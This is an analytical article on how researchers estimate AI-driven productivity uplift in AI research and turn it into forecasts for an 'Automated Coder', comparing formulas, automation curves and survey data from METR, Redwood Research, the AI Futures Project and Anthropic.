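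So far every line of code has counted equally. But AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding, such as writing the code for a large experiment. Kwa therefore models the two kinds as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and assumes that the uplift on high-stakes code is the cube root of the uplift on low-stakes code.

If researchers split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI, an eightfold rise in total lines requires an uplift of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code. With AI, low-stakes code takes about a quarter of the coding time but makes up about three quarters of the lines. The total value of the code rises by a factor of about 6.2, and researcher uplift is the square root of that, or 2.49x.

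The result is 2.66x if low-stakes code took 30% of coding time before AI, and 2.33x if it took 90%. Kwa rejects shares outside this range because a lower share would require an uplift above 45x on low-stakes code, and a higher one would mean that researchers had spent almost none of their coding time on high-stakes work. These results depend more on the assumed elasticity than the earlier ones did. At a low-stakes share of 30%, changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 shifts the result by up to 17%.

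The estimated speed-up could fall to about 2x if AI writes wordier code than humans do. With his rough correction for wordiness, which leaves a 4.4x rise in code, the version with two kinds of code gives a speed-up of 1.84x to 2.08x. A company could easily get a better correction by asking an AI to delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then comparing how much remains.

People may also write concise code that is barely useful. METR staff, for example, have used AI to build a web page for following long agent runs, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Redwood Research earlier guessed, for the same reason, that AI writing 90% of a company's code would make its engineers less than 2x as productive. Kwa replies that his formulas already allow for some of this, because each additional piece of code adds less than the one before.

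He also argues that such code can't be worthless. METR staff mostly get a speed-up of less than 25x on it. If someone chooses to spend an hour with AI on a job that would take 25 hours by hand, they presumably think it is worth at least an hour of ordinary coding. Such code is then worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that would take the same time to write by hand. This minimum still allows a large discount, and it too depends on people choosing sensibly.

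They may not, because coding with AI can be fun and a company may reward people for visible output. Kwa expects this distortion to grow with uplift, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor. A growing distortion harms a forecast more, because it makes the trend too steep as well as too high. Some of the extra code may also go into products such as Claude Code, which can earn money for Anthropic without advancing its research. Kwa accepts that if the uplift were mostly in jobs other than research, research would have sped up less.

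Other considerations raise the estimate. If AI made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas result would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. If the eightfold count covers only the first half of the quarter, it would be on trend to exceed 10x by the end of June. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x.

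Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, agrees that 2x is plausible for a single researcher but thinks that Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. The Cobb-Douglas formula would turn that into a researcher uplift of only 1.6x. He is also more worried about which employees the count includes. The gap between 1.6x and 2.5x therefore comes mainly from the quality of Anthropic's code, so a better production function would not close it.

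### Extra staff, faster staff and whole companies

Running many AI agents at once is more like hiring extra engineers than like speeding up the existing ones. The AI Futures Project's square-root rule accounts for this by raising the amount of coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so having 100 times as many engineers is equivalent to making the existing ones 10 times as fast. In the group's median settings for the start of 2026, AI had the same effect as having 1.8 times as many engineers, which corresponds to a serial coding uplift of about 1.34x.

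This square root is unrelated to the one in the Cobb-Douglas result. That one comes from the guess that researchers spent half of their time coding. Kwa's 2.83x is already a serial figure, so taking another root would discount it twice.

The power of 0.5 is uncertain. At 0.3, a hundred times as many engineers would increase speed only 4x. The power may also change over time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort depends on the means of dividing, coordinating and combining work as well as on the amount of labour. Anthropic's agent teams, which let a project use more computation at once, are one such means. Extra agents will speed up research more if these means improve, and less if the number of agents grows faster than the ability to coordinate them.

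It is also hard to infer a company's speed-up from the speed-ups of its employees. In the comments on Redwood Research's post about the 4x survey, one reader argued that most employees could become four times as productive while the company barely sped up, because its tightest remaining bottleneck limits its pace. The reader added that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it transformed and have not yet noticed which tasks now hold them up. Another reader replied that a company can move people and money to the bottleneck. Greenblatt agreed that individual gains do not simply average into a company's gain, but doubted that this was the main reason serial uplift was below 4x.

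Even the definition of serial uplift compares two different kinds of work. A comment on Redwood Research's post points out that people working several times faster without AI would still write less code than today's staff do with AI, because writing it by hand would still take a lot of work, and would do more of other things. Estimating serial uplift therefore requires judging how valuable that other work would be, which may explain why careful people give different estimates.

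In those comments Greenblatt put serial researcher uplift at about 1.3x with Opus 4.5, compared with his 1.55x for Mythos Preview. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited his private estimate of 1.7x. Kokotajlo used that estimate, surveys and METR's trials to reach a median of 2x for coding alone, assuming that uplift is higher on coding than on research as a whole. Kwa's central estimate for researchers is therefore higher than Kokotajlo's for coding, even though AI helps most with coding.

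The difference affects forecasts. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's post that if he came to believe serial uplift was 4x, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already closer to the milestone, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

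Greenblatt's conversion starts from a simple case. If everyone at a company worked *X* times as fast and also had *X* times as much computing power for experiments, research would go *X* times as fast. When the two inputs grow by different factors, he combines them with another Cobb-Douglas formula:

research speed = labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

Labour is serial researcher uplift, and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. If computing power does not change, compute is 1, and an uplift of 4x makes research 4^0.55 (about 2.15) times as fast.

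Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster research does not by itself make training runs grow faster, so a 2.15x speed-up in algorithmic progress gives an overall speed-up of (2/3) × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.77x. Redwood Research's post gives this as 1.75x.

The exponents are judgements rather than measurements. Greenblatt finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. With the same 4x uplift, progress would be about 2.1x as fast under the first pair and 1.3x as fast under the second. He trusts this kind of formula only for increases of less than about 30x, because compute might limit research more severely beyond that. The formula gives the speed at a given moment and doesn't account for further improvements becoming harder to find.

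The conversion gives modest numbers for current uplift. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x converts to overall AI progress about 1.18 times as fast, and Kwa's estimate of 2.5x converts to about 1.44 times as fast. Researchers could therefore be more than twice as productive without contradicting Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace. Kwa thinks that he and Anthropic were probably estimating different quantities.

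According to readers of Redwood Research's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the "total factor speed up" from coding models was perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. If he meant the pace of all AI progress, Greenblatt's formula implies a researcher uplift of about 1.45x to 1.6x. If he meant only the speed of research, it implies 1.3x to 1.4x. Both ranges are close to Greenblatt's guesses and far below 4x. This is only a rough check, because Amodei's figure is also an opinion and he gave it before Mythos Preview was in wide use inside Anthropic.

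### How much uplift would double the pace

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Estimates of the researcher uplift needed to reach it differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Source | What has to double | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Speed of research, with compute fixed | about 3.5x |
| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's post | All AI progress | about 5.3x |
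| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads its model | All AI progress | about 8x |
| Anthropic | All AI progress | about ten times a surveyed 4x |

The 3.5x and 5.3x figures both come from Greenblatt's formula and differ only in what is doubled, research speed or the speed of total progress. An uplift of 3.5x doubles the speed of research, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If larger training runs supply a third of all progress and continue at their old pace, research has to become 2.5 times as fast to double the speed of total progress, which requires an uplift of 5.3x.

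The 8x reflects a real but fairly small disagreement. Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with somewhat different constants. His formula would also give 8x if the exponent on labour were 0.44 instead of 0.55. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), further automation of coding matters less and less as computing power for experiments becomes the limit. Clearer definitions would not settle how soon that happens, because it depends on how AI research works.

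Anthropic said that a doubling of overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the 4x in its survey on Mythos Preview. Read literally, this means about 40x, which would require the exponent on labour in Greenblatt's formula to be about 0.25, less than half his preferred value. Anthropic says this is because promising ideas have to be tested at scale, which requires computing power. It does not give the exponent or the formula behind its estimate.

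Differing definitions may also explain part of this gap. If Greenblatt's 1.55x is right, and survey answers exaggerate serial uplift by the same ratio at every level, an answer of 40x would correspond to a serial uplift of about 15x. Anthropic also accounts for diminishing returns over time, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out. He accepts that Anthropic's figure might be reasonable on its own survey's scale, but is very sceptical that a true serial uplift of 40x would only double progress. He wants Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

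Greenblatt's uncertainty about the exponent on labour spans much of the table. An uplift of 3.7x would double all progress if the exponent were 0.7, but it would take about 21x if the exponent were 0.3, which he also finds somewhat plausible. A forecaster could know today's researcher uplift exactly, and how fast it was growing, and still be unsure by several doublings of uplift when the pace of overall progress would reach 2x.

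Kwa expects researcher uplift to reach his 3.5x threshold perhaps within about a year. He also warns that research could speed up by much more than 2x before Anthropic's threshold is met, because that threshold counts only the speed-up due to AI. Computing power roughly triples each year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies research speed by about 1.6 annually even if researchers get no faster. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would be about five times as fast, with AI assistance accounting for only a factor of two.

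## Choosing the curve: what each shape assumes about how tasks get automated

Forecasters have few uplift measurements to fit, so they derive the shape of their curve from assumptions about how AI takes over research tasks. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, more because it had changed how it modelled the automation of AI research than because of new evidence.

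### How automated work becomes uplift

Amdahl's law gives the simplest link between automation and uplift. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand, and AI does nine hours' worth of it almost instantly. One hour of human work remains, so the job goes ten times as fast. If AI then takes over half of that last hour, uplift doubles to 20x, even though the automated share of the work has risen only from 90% to 95%. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time, uplift is:

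*U* = 1/(1 − *f*)

Each task counts here in proportion to the time people would need for it without AI.

In his forecasting note for METR (2026), Kwa applies this formula to AI research as a whole. He assumes that people work only on tasks that AI cannot do, that AI never keeps them waiting, and that doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. *U* is then parallel uplift, because moving everyone onto the remaining tasks has the same effect on those tasks as hiring more people. Kwa guesses that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

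### From a logistic to an exponential

Kwa also assumes that *f* follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute:

*f* = 1/(1 + (*E*/*H*)^(−*v*))

*E* is effective compute, and *H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work. The constant *v* sets how quickly greater capability leads to more automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*) to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

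The next step does not appear in Kwa's note, but it uses only his two formulas. Putting the second into the first gives:

*U* − 1 = *f*/(1 − *f*) = (*E*/*H*)^*v*

Each doubling of effective compute therefore multiplies uplift minus one by the same factor, 2^*v*. If effective compute grows exponentially over time, so does uplift minus one. In this simplest case, Kwa's logistic is the same curve as the AI Futures Project's rule that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate.

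Uplift minus one can grow exponentially while the share of work that AI can do follows a logistic, even though a logistic levels off, because uplift depends on the share of work that is left. As uplift minus one doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the automated share rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The share rises by less each time, but each of the later steps removes nearly half of the remaining human work.

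Kwa's parameters imply that uplift minus one doubles about every 5 to 14 months. He assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The doubling time is then ln 2/(*v* · ln 13) years, and Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. His colleague David Rein prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for 1/*v*, which gives about 7 to 14 months. These doubling times depend on inputs that Kwa describes as "basically educated guesses".

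The doubling time stays constant only while effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. If computing power stopped growing and software efficiency still improved fivefold a year, the same values of *v* would give a doubling time of 8 to 22 months.

Also, the two rules match exactly only for parallel uplift, whereas the AI Futures Project extrapolates the serial speed-up in coding. While uplift is small, converting parallel to serial uplift with the group's square-root rule hardly affects the doubling time. But when parallel uplift minus one doubles from 100 to 200, serial uplift minus one rises only from about 9 to 13, and in the long run it takes twice as long to double. A forecaster who expects serial uplift minus one to keep doubling at today's pace therefore needs another reason for the curve to steepen.

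A closely related curve gives a very different forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research by assuming that the share of tasks only people can do falls by a fixed percentage for every 1% rise in the level of AI technology. Near full automation, this curve behaves just like Kwa's logistic. At the start, under Amdahl's law, it makes uplift itself grow exponentially, whereas Kwa's logistic makes uplift minus one grow exponentially.

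METR's survey medians of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026 illustrate the difference. Uplift rose by 54% between those dates, while uplift minus one rose from 0.3 to 1, more than tripling. Three more years of exponential growth at the same rate would bring uplift to 7.3x if uplift itself is what grows exponentially, or to 38x if uplift minus one is.

### Ceilings on automation

In Kwa's model, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. He calls this assumption conservative, but others expect automation to stop well short of 100%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people do with AI, and treats the novel part of a task as the part that AI cannot speed up. If a tenth of all research stayed novel in this sense, the automated share could not exceed 90%.

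The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view of coding. Its logistic curve has a ceiling of 105%, and coding is fully automated once the curve passes 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better than AI at some coding tasks, which the group considers unrealistic. The choice of 105% in particular has less support, and Kwa calls it "somewhat arbitrary" in METR's note.

A single formula covers all of these cases. Write *x* for (*E*/*H*)^*v*, which grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, and *K* for the ceiling. The automated share is then *K* times the logistic, and Amdahl's law gives:

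*U* − 1 = *Kx*/(1 + (1 − *K*)*x*)

If *K* is 1, the right-hand side is *x*, and uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *K* is less than 1, uplift minus one follows a logistic curve that levels off at *K*/(1 − *K*). With a 90% ceiling, that limit is 9, so uplift never passes 10x. If *K* is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential. With the AI Futures ceiling of 105%, the denominator reaches zero when *x* is 20, so the simple formula gives infinite uplift at a finite level of capability.

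| Doublings of *x*, starting from *x* = 1 | Uplift, 90% ceiling | Uplift, 100% ceiling | Uplift, 105% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | 2x | 2.1x |
| 1 | 2.5x | 3x | 3.3x |
| 2 | 3.6x | 5x | 6.3x |
| 3 | 5x | 9x | 15x |
| 4 | 6.5x | 17x | 85x |
| 5 | 7.9x | 33x | no human work left |

The three curves start between 1.8x and 2.1x, too close together for any published measurement of uplift to tell them apart. After four doublings, which would take about 20 to 54 months on Kwa's parameters, they differ by a factor of 13.

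### How fast the automated work goes

The infinite uplift appears because the formula treats automated work as taking no time at all. If AI does its share of the work *s* times as fast as people would, Amdahl's law becomes:

*U* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose AI can do 95% of the work but only ten times as fast as people. The human part takes 5% of the original time and the AI part takes 9.5%, for a total of 14.5%. The uplift is therefore 6.9x, rather than the 20x it would be if the AI part took no time. Even at 100% automation, uplift would be only 10x.

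A speed of 10x has the same effect on the curve as a 90% ceiling, because (1 − *f*) + *f*/10 equals 1 − 0.9*f*. A forecaster with only uplift figures could not tell whether AI was failing at a tenth of the work or could eventually do all of it, but only ten times as fast as people. Faster chips could help in the second case by raising AI's speed, but they would not help AI with tasks it cannot do.

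Kwa leaves this limit out, arguing that AI will either run much faster than people or make up for a smaller speed advantage by running many copies at once. In the AI Futures Model, AI at first does a newly automated task somewhat faster than a human coder, then speeds up as models improve.

A ceiling above 100% steepens the curve, and a limited AI speed flattens it. With a ceiling of 105% and a speed of 21x, the two effects cancel exactly. Uplift minus one then doubles steadily until AI does all of the work, when uplift stops at 21x unless AI gets faster. Steady doubling therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people will always have some tasks left, or that automated work is nearly instant, although there is no reason to expect such an exact match.

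### When one task can partly replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions, but researchers can substitute some tasks for others. If AI makes experiments easy to set up, a team can run twenty rough ones instead of having a person think hard about which one is best. The team then needs less of the scarce human work for the same progress, so the remaining human tasks hold it back less.

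The AI Futures Project allows for a little of this when it combines coding tasks, using a setting of −2, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ of one third. This σ describes how well one coding task can replace another, not how well code can replace other research work, as in Kwa's July calculation.

Tadepalli derives the most that research output can rise when AI labour is unlimited:

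*U* = (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law again, and a 90% ceiling on automation limits uplift to 10x. If σ is one third, the exponent is −1.5 and the limit is 32x. With the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for AI research, the limit would be about 370x. A ceiling on automation still limits uplift, but the limit depends heavily on σ.

Substitution helps much less when AI speed is the limit. With 95% automation, an AI speed of 10x and a σ of one third, uplift is 7.8x, compared with 6.9x under Amdahl's law. Uplift still cannot exceed 10x, because shifting effort between tasks does not help once all of them run ten times as fast.

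Substitution also changes the growth rate. If AI labour is abundant and the automated share follows Kwa's logistic, a σ of one third turns parallel uplift into (1 + *x*)^1.5, so the doubling time of uplift minus one eventually becomes a third shorter than in the simple case. The square-root rule converts this to a serial uplift of (1 + *x*)^0.75, for which that doubling time eventually becomes a third longer. Together, the two AI Futures settings bend the serial curve slightly downward, before its 105% ceiling bends it back up.

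Unlimited AI labour is a strong assumption, because a company has limited computing power for running its models. Suppose, in Tadepalli's model, that a company can run enough AI to match the labour of nine times its human staff. Its total research labour is then ten times what the staff alone could supply, and more automation cannot raise it. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, automating others only divides the same AI labour among more tasks. A forecaster who extends the automation curve past that point must also assume that AI labour comes to need less computing power or that the company buys more.

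### Reasons to expect a logistic

Kwa gives two reasons for using a logistic in METR's note. The first is that it is the simplest curve that converts the logarithm of effective compute, which can take any value, into a fraction between 0 and 1. The second is that once AI does more than half of human research, he expects each further unit of capability to automate a constant share of the work people still do. The upper end of a logistic behaves this way.

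Tadepalli reaches the same upper end from task lengths. He assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks longer than a given length falls by the same factor each time that length doubles. If AI can do the tasks shorter than its time horizon, every doubling of the horizon removes the same share of the remaining human work. METR has measured the horizon doubling every four to seven months, so the human share should fall exponentially over time.

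If each task can be automated once AI reaches a certain level of capability, the automated share at any moment is the proportion of tasks whose required level AI has reached. Choosing an automation curve therefore means assuming how hard the tasks in AI research are, including the many that AI cannot yet do.

Two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, described that difficulty differently. According to the AI Futures Project, both split research and development into many tasks and specify how much more effective compute 100% automation requires than 20%. A logistic with a 100% ceiling gives no such figure, because it never reaches 100%. Even going from 20% to 99% would take about 8,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for *v* and about 80 billion times as much at the slow end, so a forecaster who chooses a logistic also needs to know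 *v*.

### Reasons to doubt it

A curve's simplicity is a weak reason to trust its upper end, because other simple curves also stay between 0 and 1. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI can do 50% of the work now and 73% after one more step of progress. One fits a logistic curve to these figures, and the other assumes that task difficulty follows a bell curve. After the second step, they expect 88% and 89% automation, a difference too small for any survey to detect. After the fourth, they expect 98.2% and 99.3%. Under Amdahl's law, those shares imply uplifts of 56x and about 146x.

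Kwa's other argument applies only once AI does more than half of the work. He estimated that AI did 25% to 50% of it in January 2026, so data from that period come from the lower part of the curve, while the forecast depends on the upper part.

The remaining tasks may also differ in kind from those AI has already taken over. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mention a lack of research taste (judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck. Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires. If he is right, a single curve may describe both kinds of task, but it will be too smooth if taste is a separate and harder skill.

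Uneven difficulty could make growth in uplift slow down temporarily. Suppose the automation of 80% of research work follows one logistic curve, and the automation of the other 20% follows the same curve six doublings of *x* later. From the point where AI can do half of the easier work, uplift minus one grows by 73% over the first doubling of *x* but only 39% over the fourth. Uplift is still below 5x then, and growth has slowed because AI can do nearly all of the easier work but little of the rest. By the eighth doubling, growth is back to 74%. A forecaster who saw only the slowdown could wrongly conclude that uplift was approaching a permanent ceiling.

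Automation may also arrive in jumps. An agent that can write and launch an experiment but needs a person to check the results each morning completes one round a day. A slightly better agent that can check its own results might complete several rounds overnight, and the company can then reorganize the whole workflow around it.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) provides some evidence on how smoothly AI's abilities improve, using thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. In a crashing wave, AI fails at tasks of a certain length until a new model can suddenly do them. In a rising tide, success rates improve more gradually across tasks of many lengths. The evaluations fit a rising tide, with success rates improving at a similar pace for short and long tasks. The task length AI could handle at a given success rate doubled about every 2.7 months, though this figure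 also depends on how steeply success falls with task length.

These results make sudden jumps in ability look less likely, at least for ordinary jobs. They are weaker evidence about automation, because a company may wait to automate a task until AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Suppose companies require 95% reliability, and success rates on most tasks climb together from 80% to 96%. Companies would fully automate almost nothing for most of that time, then a large share of the work at once. Conversely, even sudden jumps in ability could produce a smooth automation curve if tasks differed so much in length that AI became able to do a few more of them every month.

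The list of tasks can also change. AI could take over everything researchers did in 2025 while they moved on to new kinds of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, which applies when people use extra speed to take on larger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. A research team might use its agents to run many more experiments and spend just as many hours deciding what the results mean. Automation of the old tasks would be nearly complete, but people would still have plenty to do on the new ones, so a curve fitted to the old tasks would overstate the uplift.

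### How to test the shape

A forecaster who calculates *f* from uplift with Amdahl's formula cannot use that *f* to check the formula. Kwa suggests more direct ways to learn how fast automation responds to capability. Companies could list what they automate each year, or give older models the jobs that people now hand to newer ones. Researchers could also combine time horizons with the distribution of task lengths, after correcting for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work.

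Another test uses the return to capability, which is the percentage rise in research productivity from a fixed improvement in AI. Cunningham and colleagues measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that since the launch of coding agents, each extra point on the index has raised productivity in AI research by about 9%, and they see ample evidence that the return has been increasing recently.

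The simple logistic also predicts an increasing return, so one is not necessarily a sign of faster-than-exponential growth. In that model, a 1% increase in effective compute raises uplift by about *v* × *f* percent. The return therefore doubles as the automated share, *f*, goes from 25% to 50%, then levels off as the share approaches 100%. With a 105% ceiling and nearly instant AI, the return would keep rising, while with a 90% ceiling it would start to fall once parallel uplift passed about 3.2x. A return that was still rising well beyond that level would rule out a 90% ceiling, at least in the version without substitution. Most of the estimates for 2026 are below 3.2x, so a rising return now is compatible with all three curves.

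## Fitting the curve and reading off a date

If uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, the arrival date of the Automated Coder depends only on coding uplift today, the doubling time, and the uplift at which the milestone is reached. The AI Futures Project published this method on 16 August 2026, in an update by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, and thinks it is the best simple model for predicting that date. Each of the three researchers chose his own inputs. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at the milestone.

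### The three inputs

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower result of METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound on current coding uplift, because keen AI users stayed away from that trial. Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview gave a much higher figure of 4x. He settles on 2x, slightly above Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for research labour as a whole.

He gets a doubling time of about 3.5 months from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction, but he uses five months because Lifland and Greenblatt both sense that the true figure is longer, and he partly defers to them. Greenblatt estimates an uplift of 1.3x with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 1.7x by August 2026. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.3 to 0.7 in nine months, a doubling time of about 7.4 months.

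The third input is the hardest to observe, because no company has an Automated Coder yet. The group's full simulation, the AI Futures Model, gives an uplift of 32x at the milestone in the median case. Kokotajlo uses 20x because the simulation ignores the option of having AI do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. With that option, a company could do without its engineers before AI matched them at everything, as long as AI could complete every task. By the group's square-root rule, working 20 times as fast is equivalent to having 400 times as many engineers.

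In the comments on the AI Futures Project's update, a reader questioned whether any level of uplift could mark the milestone. The reader argued that multiplying programmers' output still gives zero if a company has no programmers, and wanted evidence of AI working without them. A reply argued that uplift is a reasonable proxy because AI is gradually taking over the coding until it can do all of it. The reader later suggested that the proxy could fail in either direction. Managers who cannot code might hand whole projects to AI well before uplift reaches 32x, or the best programmers might pass 32x while nobody else could yet direct the AI.

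### From the inputs to a date

Write *P* for present uplift, *A* for uplift at the Automated Coder and *d* for the doubling time. The wait is:

*t* = *d* · log₂[(*A* − 1)/(*P* − 1)]

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time. All these dates are calculated from the formula, starting in mid-August 2026, and the group did not publish them as forecasts.

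| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Calculated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 9 months | 4.25 | 38 | October 2029 |
| Automated Coder at 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

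The endpoint is uncertain, but it affects the date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months, and raising it to 100x delays it by only a year. Present uplift matters more, especially when it is low. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x is too small for METR's trial to detect reliably, but it moves the date by almost a year, because uplift minus one is five times as large at 1.2x.

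The wait is proportional to the doubling time, and nine months is not an extreme value. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt guesses that the speed-up for research engineering is 1.75x and that the Automated Coder is four years away. If the endpoint is 20x, those guesses imply a doubling time of about ten months.

Changing several inputs together widens the range further. A present uplift of 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months give May 2027, while an uplift of 1.2x, a doubling time of nine months and an endpoint of 32x give January 2032. Some of these errors are likely to occur together. For example, Anthropic's surveys, taken at face value, give both a high present uplift and a short doubling time.

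With Kokotajlo's uplift estimates, the group's full simulation gives a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031, according to a reader who quoted the figures from the group's website. The simulation's median is about seven months earlier than the simple formula's, despite its higher endpoint, because its doubling time shortens along the way. Kokotajlo gives this version about half the weight in his overall forecast.

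With Halstead's inputs, the simulation gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's weaknesses in "epistemics and alignment" could come to hold back coding. These weaknesses already reduce uplift, so the trend partly accounts for them, but growth in uplift could slow if AI improves more slowly in these areas than in technical skill.

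All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group adopted this condition explicitly in August 2026. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming none. A regulation or a voluntary pause could therefore delay the Automated Coder without showing that the uplift curve was wrong.

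The simple formula's date is also close to what Kokotajlo already believed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Kokotajlo says he guessed his inputs without calculating the result, but Lifland had seen results from the simple model before choosing his own.

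The group's Q3.5 update, which gives a 2027 forecast for a more demanding milestone, is more recent than the August inputs.

### Two surveys and a correction

The survey evidence for the doubling time consists of two points. The first is from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025. Seven researchers tried early versions of the model on their own work, and six estimated their productivity gains, at 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25x. The second point is the 4x figure for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

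The AI Futures Project counts seven months between the two. In that time, uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling took about two months.

The AI Futures Project then lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes internal benchmarks, and Mythos Preview appeared to score above the trend of earlier models. If uplift depends on capability, some of the jump to 4x came from a leap in capability that may not happen again. The group therefore replaced the model's real release date with the later date when the long-term trend would have reached that capability. At 3.5 months each, 3.6 doublings take about 12.5 months, so the correction implies that Mythos Preview arrived about five and a half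 months early.

A separate analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, finds a lead of similar size. It compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and converts the difference in their index scores into about 2.9 doublings of METR's time horizon, from roughly 12 hours to 87. But both calculations start from the model's score on a capability index, so they are not independent of each other.

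That score has large error bars because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. The later part of the trend is between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier part, depending on where Anthropic places the bend.

If Mythos Preview was a single leap, 3.5 months is the better guide to the future doubling time. But if it was the start of a faster trend, the correction removes real acceleration, and two months is closer. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled within a year, which gives some support to the faster trend. With a doubling time of two months and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the formula gives spring 2027, a year earlier than his medians do.

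The correction also assumes that better models cause the rise in uplift. Four of the seven researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 survey attributed most of their gain to Claude Code rather than to the model's improvement over its predecessor. If tools and practice matter that much, a model's score on a capability index is a poor guide to when researchers would have reached a given uplift.

### How fragile the early point is

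Small changes to the 1.25x have a large effect on the doubling time. The results below are arithmetic, without the correction for Mythos Preview.

| Early uplift | Late uplift | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 4x | 1.4 months |
| 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| 1.4x | 4x | 2.4 months |
| 1.25x | 3x | 2.3 months |
| 1.25x | 5x | 1.75 months |

Moving the early figure by 0.15x in each direction changes the doubling time more than moving the late one by 1x. This is because raising the early figure from 1.25x to 1.4x increases uplift by only 12%, but increases uplift minus one by 60%.

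An error of 0.15 would not be surprising with six answers. The choice of average alone makes almost that much difference. Anthropic's 4x is a geometric mean, which averages the answers by multiplying them, and the geometric mean of the six earlier answers is 1.35x. Comparing the two geometric means gives a doubling time of 2.3 months. How the seven were chosen is also unclear. The AI Futures Project notes that they came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while Anthropic's system card describes them only as "a small number of members of technical staff".

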